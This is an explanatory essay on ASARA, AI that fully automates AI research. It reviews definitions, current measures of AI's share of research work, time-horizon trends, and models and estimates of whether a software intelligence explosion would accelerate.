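# ASARA: AI that fully automates AI research, as a forecasting milestone

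## What ASARA means and how near AI systems are to it

ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", means AI that can do every task in AI research and development, so that a company could keep improving its AI without human researchers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the idea in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Forecasters care about the milestone because AI would from then on do the work of improving AI.

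In 1966, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. Sceptics often reply that computer chips would hold this process back, because better chips take years to design and manufacture. Eth and Davidson therefore ask whether AI could improve very quickly through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

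The question depends on splitting AI progress into two sources, compute and software. Compute is the computing power used to train AI, run it and test ideas on it. Developers get more by spending more or buying better chips. Software is everything else, including algorithms, training data, fine-tuning (further training that fits a model to a role) and the tools that developers build around a model. Forethought's example of progress from compute is GPT-3, basically a scaled-up GPT-2, which could hold a conversation and write working code, whereas GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. ChatGPT is an example of progress from software, because OpenAI made it by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to converse usefully. Better software can also do the same job with less compute. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012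 and 2019.

### Two definitions

In the March 2025 paper, ASARA means AI "able to substitute for any remote R&D workers" at the leading AI companies. "Remote" excludes people who install servers or run chip factories. "Any" makes the definition strict, so an AI that could fill nineteen out of twenty research jobs would not qualify.

The definition doesn't specify how much research labour the AIs provide. Davidson and Tom Houlden acknowledge this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), where they call ASARA "a vague term". A company could replace each researcher with one slightly better AI, which would hardly change the amount of research labour, or with a million far better ones. Both count as full automation, but they would have very different effects on the pace of progress.

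Davidson and Houlden define ASARA as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies research labour by 900. They offer this definition as a convention and say that the most important thing is to pick one and keep to it. According to Forethought, an earlier survey of five AI researchers had used the same definition, so Davidson and Houlden could use its answers directly. Eth seems to have coined the acronym, since later interviewers credit him with it.

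For a company with 1,000 researchers, the stipulation means 30,000 AI systems doing the work of 900,000 people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Eth, Davidson and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, give a way to estimate whether such a company could run that many in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI has enough compute to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way.

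That estimate assumes expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models do. The first systems to match human researchers may cost far more, because they might need to generate huge amounts of text for each useful thought, or make many attempts and keep the best. If matching one researcher's daily work took more than roughly 11 million tokens, some 22 times the central figure, OpenAI's entire capacity could not supply the work of 900,000 researchers. Such an AI could stand in for any researcher, and so meet the March definition, but its owner could not run enough copies to meet the August one.

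Davidson and Houlden also compare ASARA with two milestones from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. The "superhuman coder" matches the best humans at coding but lags in research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. The "superhuman AI researcher" matches the best human researcher. Davidson and Houlden argue that ASARA falls short of the superhuman AI researcher because each AI is only as good as the person it replaces, and the best researcher is probably worth much more than 30 average ones. They conclude that ASARA is "probably closer" to the superhuman coder.

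This placement is a little awkward because the March definition requires a system that could substitute for *any* researcher, and a coder without research taste could not. Elsewhere in the August paper, the starting systems match top human experts in all parts of AI research, which sounds more like the higher milestone. The difference matters because *AI 2027* puts the speed-up at 5 times for the superhuman coder and 417 times for the superhuman AI researcher.

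### What AI researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. To avoid leading the participants, they defined ASARA more loosely, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models. Today's coding agents already meet that definition, so the interviews are more about progress toward full automation than about the milestone itself.

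Seven of the 25 participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviewers had invited 182 people, who were not chosen at random. Seven participants came from a search for papers on topics such as self-improving AI, and ten came through referrals and professional contacts. People who don't take the subject seriously were presumably less likely to accept.

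Twenty of the 25 participants ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. Researchers at the companies mostly thought steady improvement would be enough to get there, while academics more often saw obstacles that require a conceptual breakthrough. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, though 16 of the transcripts include some doubt about explosive growth.

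Each camp had an explanation for the other's views. One researcher who had left a frontier company said that people inside the labs had seen a series of confident arguments about AI's limits turn out false. Sceptics replied that the labs answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. One participant said that raising the topic in academia can get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These interviews are good evidence that the divide exists, but the sample is too small and self-selected to show reliably how wide it is.

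Fifteen participants, from both sides of the divide, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that AI can already produce thousands of ideas, and that the hard part is validation, or telling the few good ones from the rest.

Eight participants named coding ability as a warning sign. A professor suggested 10,000 lines of generated code without an error. Several pointed to the length of task that AI can finish alone, and one wanted to know when that would reach 40 hours, which may be five doublings away. Five would look for a single striking demonstration, such as a newly discovered algorithm. Others mentioned AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, or models that nobody can understand any more. Two said it would be a sign if a company kept its best models to itself. Half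 of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on release expected companies to do this, which would hide much of the other evidence from outsiders.

A year later, several of these signs have appeared or nearly appeared. Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. But AI companies still employ thousands of researchers, so the signs seem more useful for judging whether ASARA is near than whether it has arrived.

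### How much of the work AI does in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. According to its *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This share measures lines of code that reach production, not decisions, so even at 100% people might still be choosing every experiment. An engineer still directs and reviews much of what Claude writes. The typical engineer now merges eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The increase in code has also made human review a new bottleneck.

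A second figure is closer to the definition because it measures a share of work. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026 AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work while people supervised it only at a high level, and that by August this share had reached 26%. But a system that needs high-level supervision cannot yet replace the supervisor, whose contribution may be the most valuable. Claude also does some jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, it shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. If the 26% includes jobs like that, the share can rise without the human workload shrinking.

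Claude is already better than people at some research tasks when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. In a more open-ended trial, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

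Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had gone off course, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But these were all moments at which the human had chosen badly, and on a separate set of 127 moments at which the human's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic therefore still counts research judgment as a human advantage.

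#### Time horizons

Company figures are hard to compare, so many forecasters rely on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. This was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

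The trend is more robust than the individual time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal spread between people, could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

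A more serious limit for ASARA is that time horizons can be measured only on tasks with answers that someone can check, and much research has no such answers. METR's November update tried some tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is an ordinary part of AI research, so this is one job in which models cannot yet replace researchers.

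Work inside the companies also looks messier than the benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with the time horizons that their models' general benchmark scores would predict. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The internal tasks differ from METR's, which may account for part of the gap, but a gap this large would be hard to explain that way alone.

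#### Whether research is going faster

One can also measure whether AI is improving faster than it used to, instead of looking at tasks. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

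The evidence is limited. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to an October 2026 article on the news site Decrypt. In an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, since a lot can change in two months and "major factor" doesn't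 specify how large the effect was. But the doubling at Anthropic may not hold for the whole industry.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling in three steps to estimate how much more research labour it implies, if the doubling is real.

1. Overall progress combines growth in compute with progress in software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all of the extra speed, so software progress must more than double. Cotra puts it at 2 to 3 times the old rate. (If software had supplied exactly half of past progress, the answer would be 3.)
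2. Software progress in turn needs both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model in which the two matter equally, the speed of software progress goes with the square root of labour. A 2-fold to 3-fold speed-up then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain. It is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower guess, that making researchers about 5 times faster would be enough to double overall progress.

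Ten times the labour is far short of Davidson and Houlden's 900 times, about a third of the way in doublings (3.3 out of 9.8). The comparison is rough, because the 10 describes human researchers who work faster with AI's help and the 900 describes AI that works without them. It still shows how partial automation could double a company's pace of research while the company needs its whole research staff. Anthropic's alarm threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, but crossing it would not mean that Anthropic has ASARA.

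#### When the gap might close

Chan and colleagues extrapolate the trend in time horizons and project that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. They think even full automation by about then should be taken seriously. METR's latest figures give a similar result. A time horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach roughly 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, by mid-2028.

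Naam's comparison suggests that time horizons on real research tasks are shorter than on the benchmark by a factor of 33. If that factor stayed constant, real tasks would lag by about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's pace. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. A time horizon also describes tasks that a model completes half the time, whereas ASARA has to handle the harder ones too. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

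## Why automated research might speed itself up: the feedback loop and the returns to research

Suppose a company has ASARA and a fixed stock of chips. Its AI researchers find a way to run the same AI on half the compute, so the company can now run twice as many AI researchers. The larger workforce finds the next improvement, and the loop repeats. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the amount of work needed for each improvement, and slows down if it grows more slowly.

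### A toy model

Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with a model in which all progress comes from writing papers. It starts with one AI that writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency. The same chips can then run two AIs, and four after the next doubling. Each AI needs less computing power to run but never gets smarter or faster. Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for each doubling grows.

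| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months taken | Papers needed, growing 1.5 times | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number of papers needed triples each time, every doubling takes 50% longer than the one before and progress keeps slowing. If it grows by a factor of only 1.5, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Any number of doublings then takes less than 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months in total, so the model implies infinite progress by the end of the eighth month.

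Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field takes this infinity literally. Such a curve may fit part of the process well and stop fitting once the process nears some limit, just as exponential growth describes a population until it becomes overcrowded. Ord also notes that models like this one describe a "labour explosion", since the AIs become more numerous but not more intelligent. Real AI researchers could work on increasing both their numbers and their intelligence, so the model may understate what could happen.

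### The returns to research

The returns to research, r, determine which of the two outcomes occurs. r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work done in the field so far) doubles. Software here includes capability as well as efficiency. An improvement counts as one doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

The threshold at r = 1 follows in three steps.

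1. If doubling cumulative effort doubles software r times, then doubling software once requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The work needed for each successive doubling grows by the same factor.
2. When AI does all the research on fixed compute, each doubling of software also doubles the workforce.
3. Time is work divided by workforce, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

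At r = 1, each doubling of software takes as long as the last. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and at r = 3 it takes 37% less time. The toy model's two cases correspond to r values of about 0.6 and 1.7.

Eth and Davidson calculate how quickly software would improve under each value of r if the first doubling took a month. With r = 0.7, the next doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, which they think is roughly comparable to a year of recent progress from software and compute combined. Progress could therefore be fast for a while even if each doubling took longer than the last. With r = 3, the next doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months if r never fell. But r must fall eventually, because software on given hardware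 cannot improve forever.

These timings assume that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Davidson and Houlden's simulation relaxes this assumption with the parallel-labour exponent, p. Changing p affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, but it doesn't move the threshold.

The more basic assumption is that each doubling of effort keeps producing the same number of doublings in software. Eth and Davidson support it partly by analogy with technologies such as solar panels and transistors, whose cost has fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, over several orders of magnitude. But those trends involve production rather than research, and they name this assumption as one of the more likely sources of an error that would overturn their analysis.

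### Estimates from past research

Human researchers also face diminishing returns, so we can estimate r from their work before ASARA exists. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson do this for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. They say to take this figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

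Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied more careful statistical methods to several fields. Their estimate of the returns to research in computer vision, the field closest to modern AI, has become the usual starting point. They compared the number of researchers in the field with the fall in the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard.

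| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for satisfiability solvers is entirely above 1. Erdil and colleagues had their best data in computer chess, where the Stockfish program's playing strength gives a detailed record of progress, and they estimated r there at only 0.83. They also found that simply dividing growth rates probably overestimates the returns in chess by a lot, which is a reason to distrust the estimate of 4 for algorithms in general.

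Eth and Davidson first estimate r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. They adjust upward from the computer vision estimate because it leaves out new capabilities and techniques applied after training, either of which could as much as double r. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 because growing compute helped past researchers.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden later replaced this range with a chain of explicit adjustments to the vision estimate.

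1. They double r from 1.4 to 2.8 for capability. A company that halves the compute needed for training can use the savings to train a better model. Davidson and Houlden treat this as worth two doublings of the number of AI researchers. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5.
2. They raise r to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, prompting and training models to reason at length. The multiplier, 1.45, is a judgement.
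3. They lower r to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. This is also a judgement.
4. They lower r to 1.7 because researchers would no longer gain access to ever larger hardware, with new easy discoveries at each scale. OpenAI's 44-fold gain in image recognition, measured at a fixed standard of performance, allows for this effect and corresponds to a doubling every 16 months. The estimate behind the 1.4 has efficiency doubling every 9 months, so Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16.
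5. They lower r to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its effective limits. They assume that the limits are ten orders of magnitude away, that r falls steadily to zero on the way there, and that software will cover three of the ten by 2030.

The result is close to the starting point only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out. Only the cut for fixed hardware directly compares two measurements, and those cover different periods (2012 to 2019 for OpenAI's and 2012 to 2022 for the other). Small choices also matter because the result is so near the threshold. If a doubling of training efficiency were worth 1.7 doublings of the workforce instead of 2, the final r would be about 1.0, and if it were worth 2.5, r would be 1.5.

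Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of about 60% that progress accelerates at first. They also make a second estimate that ignores capability and counts only savings in the compute needed to run AI. Gains in training efficiency carry over only partly to running AI, so they reduce 1.4 to about 1, then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for methods such as storing a model's numbers less precisely. They conclude that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without capability gains. But this second estimate leaves out the three downward adjustments in the main estimate, which together take r from 4 to 1.2. Cutting the second estimate by the same proportion would reduce r to between 0.3 and 0.6. Davidson and Houlden's case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on capability gains, which are the hardest part to measure.

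### Newer estimates and the 17-month calculation

The vision data predate most work on large language models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates r for three fields by comparing the growth in published papers with the growth in software efficiency. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models (90% interval 1.1 to 3.2). The intervals for computer vision (0.7 to 2.1) and reinforcement learning (0.4 to 2.7) include values below 1.

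Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress would accelerate if such values held after full automation. They split r into λ, which describes how much a larger workforce speeds up progress, and β, which describes how much harder improvements become as software advances (r = λ/β). Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent trends suggest, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, the progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

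The 17-month estimate depends on the difference between λ and β, which the data determine less precisely than their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, even though researchers working at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable. With λ lowered to 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months, and with Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.6, it takes about three years. The calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the initial speed-up from putting ASARA to work. Including that speed-up would shorten all of these times.

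### Problems with the evidence

#### Measuring effort

Papers and authors are easy to count, but they are a rough measure of research effort because ideas cross between fields. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, a design that owes much to computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out the work that produced this design, while adding every vision paper would include a lot of irrelevant work. The error matters when the omitted research has grown at a different rate from the research counted.

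Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute spending between 2022 and 2025. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, in line with its estimated share of research spending. Their figures imply an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold. This measure leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so the true value may be higher.

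It also counts growth in compute as part of research effort. In a simple model where compute keeps that two-thirds weight, holding compute fixed cuts r to a third of its value. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would then fall below 1. Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller cut for scarce experiments, from 4 to 3. This difference alone could determine whether progress accelerates.

#### Measuring software

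Most estimates of r use training efficiency, but the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one needs to run. Tadepalli (2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*) tries to measure this running efficiency more directly. The estimate relies mainly on the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, combined with three estimates based on training. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and the number of researchers about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. This is again a ratio of growth rates, a method that Erdil and colleagues found gave too high an estimate in chess.

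#### Converting capability into researchers

The standard model treats a more capable AI as equivalent to some number of weaker ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill argue that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world. If many weaker researchers can't easily replace a great one, capability gains may be worth more than the estimates assume. But intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, so measuring software by intelligence could lower r.

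Tadepalli models two kinds of progress separately instead of using a single exchange rate. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. In simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, this happened 49% of the time, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. Better data on efficiency would help most, because knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

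#### Data from years of growing compute

All of these estimates come from a period when compute was growing quickly, so they may include gains that came from more compute rather than from researchers' work. For example, some algorithms help mainly at large scale. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho argues that this makes existing estimates of r too high.

The same essay also makes a correction in the other direction. Many analyses assume that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability about 3-fold a year, but Ho now thinks 10-fold is closer, with a range of 2 to 50. Raising the estimate from 3 to 10 would roughly double r if research effort grew at the same rate as before. However, Ho attributes much of this faster progress to better training data and growing training compute rather than to a steady supply of new algorithms. After weighing both corrections, Ho considers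 a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, though still possible.

The model may also fail when applied to ASARA. Economists developed it for whole economies, in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas ASARA could multiply research labour many times over in a short period. The model implies that enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes, but in reality experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others.

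### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill think theory and historical statistics have yielded most of what they can on existing data, and they propose experiments instead. One experiment would change the training data and the algorithms separately to measure how much software progress comes from better data. If data account for most of it, they would consider an explosion less likely, though AI might also learn to produce better data. Another would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover, to test directly whether progress can continue when compute is scarce. They also suggest testing whether improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones.

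The last of these is hard to do outside the leading companies, because a full test would need a training run as large as those used for the best models. Random compute budgets seem more practical, although people working with little compute may not show what millions of AI researchers would do with it. Companies could also allow better estimates of r, without new experiments, by publishing data they already have. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.

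## How fast and how far progress would go after ASARA

The returns to research determine whether progress speeds up once AI does all the research, but not how fast it is at the start or how far it can go. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes the initial speed-up, any later acceleration, the peak rate of progress and the plateau where progress ends. Davidson and Houlden combine these in a simulation of a company that has just put ASARA to work on a fixed stock of chips. They pick random values for the uncertain inputs, calculate the resulting path of software progress, and repeat this many times to see how often progress is very fast.

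### The equations

The simulation tracks the level of software, S, which improves through research labour, L, and compute for experiments, C. Three equations relate these variables, with constants a and k that set the starting pace.

- dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1 − β)
- R = L^α × C^(1 − α)
- L = k × S

The first equation, the law of motion, gives the rate at which software improves for a given research input, R. λ again measures the gain from more research effort, and β measures the growing difficulty of improvements. The second equation combines labour and compute into the research input, with α as the weight on labour. Because it multiplies the two, it implies that extra labour can always partly make up for scarce compute, which critics dispute. The third equation is the feedback loop, in which doubling software doubles research labour.

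The rule for doubling times follows in three steps.

1. With C fixed and L proportional to S, research input grows in proportion to S^α.
2. Putting this into the law of motion and dividing by S shows that the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β).
3. Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the doubling time by 2^(β − λα).

Davidson and Houlden rewrite this using two quantities they can estimate more directly, p = λα and r = λα/β. Each doubling then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The toy model's rule, 2^(1/r − 1), is the case where p = 1. A smaller p brings this multiplier closer to 1, so progress speeds up or slows down more gently.

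To keep progress finite, Davidson and Houlden lower r by the same amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the effective limits.

### The four inputs

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Parallel-labour exponent, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to effective limits, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |

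For the first three inputs, every doubling within the range is equally likely, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The median p of 0.3 comes from a λ of 0.6 and an α of 0.5, which gives labour and compute equal weight. At that p, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.23 times as fast.

#### The initial speed-up

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about what would follow from the 900-fold increase in research labour that defines ASARA. Their estimates for the pace of AI progress ranged from 1.5 times normal (three years of progress in two) to 20 times (60 years in three). Most expected the time needed to run experiments to be the main constraint.

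They disagreed about how much more AI researchers could learn from the same compute. One thought eliminating every bug would speed up experiments by 5%, while two others thought it would make them 2 to 5 times faster. Of the three of the five who gave estimates for more than one stretch of progress, two expected the speed-up to grow over time. The third expected three years' worth of progress to come 10 times as fast, but ten years' worth to come only about 3 times as fast.

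The sample was very small, with five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interview scenario also differs from the simulation because compute kept growing and the company had extra compute for its AI workforce. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have to run that workforce on chips it could otherwise use for experiments.

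Davidson and Houlden compare several estimates. Surveys of researchers gave speed-ups of 10, 21 and 28, depending on the question, and *AI 2027*'s figures of 5 and 417 lie on either side. A simple formula gives 15. It treats ASARA's two advantages separately:

- Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8.
- Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The exponent is higher because faster thinking doesn't add people who might duplicate each other's work.

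The median of 8 is lower than almost all of these estimates. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious figure because weaker AI systems will have made many easy improvements before ASARA arrives, but the size of the discount is a judgement.

They also measure the speed-up against the pace of 2020 to 2024, so part of it may already have happened. If Cotra is right that Anthropic's software progress is now 2 to 3 times its old rate, reaching 8 times that rate would require only a further 3- or 4-fold speed-up, approximately.

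#### The distance to effective limits

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much room software has to improve by comparing AI training with human learning. They put a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 arithmetic operations and guess that training ASARA will take 10^28. If ASARA matches a human expert, its training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. They widen this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

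AI training could also become more efficient than human learning, and the largest possible gain comes from training on more data. A common rule for training language models calls for about 20 pieces of data per parameter (an adjustable number in the model). The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses, which play a similar role, but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. If the rule applied to brains, a smaller brain trained for much longer could reach the same ability with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation. The brain may follow a different rule, so Davidson and Houlden allow for a gain of 10 to 100,000 times.

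Davidson and Houlden add six other sources of improvement, including better teaching material, learning algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints, and direct communication between AIs. They guess that each is worth at least a factor of 3, and the largest up to 300. Multiplying all seven factors gives between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. They reduce the upper end to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between ASARA and human learning gives a final range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

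The estimate of how far training efficiency can improve before reaching effective physical limits is the weakest of the four inputs. The largest gain cited from Epoch AI's data is two orders of magnitude, over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. A related Forethought research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), estimates 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, but it uses the same guesses about improving on human learning, so it provides little independent support.

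### Working the median case

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every 3 months. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency alone has doubled every 8 or 9 months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to 6 months to include improvements made after the main training run, then to 3 months because they count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software, as they do in their estimate of r.

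With an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling after ASARA takes about 11 days. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the multiplier is 2^(−0.05), or 0.97, so the next doubling is only about 3% shorter. This acceleration shrinks as r falls steadily from 1.2 to zero. Once r drops below 1, a sixth of the way to the effective limits, each doubling takes longer than the last.

If the limits are 11 orders of magnitude of training efficiency away, r reaches 1 after software has doubled about 12 times, which takes four months. By then, software is improving about 10 times as fast as before ASARA, up from 8 times at the start. Over the first year, the early acceleration and the later slowdown roughly cancel out, so software doubles about 32 times, as it would if the pace had stayed at 8 times the old one. The median result therefore depends far more on the initial speed-up than on the acceleration after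 it.

Progress accelerates much more in Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, where each doubling is 24% shorter than the last. The difference comes mainly from p, which is in effect 1.4 because they set λ to 1.4 and ignore compute. Their r is also somewhat higher, at about 1.4, but with that r and a p of 0.3, each doubling would be only 6% shorter than the last.

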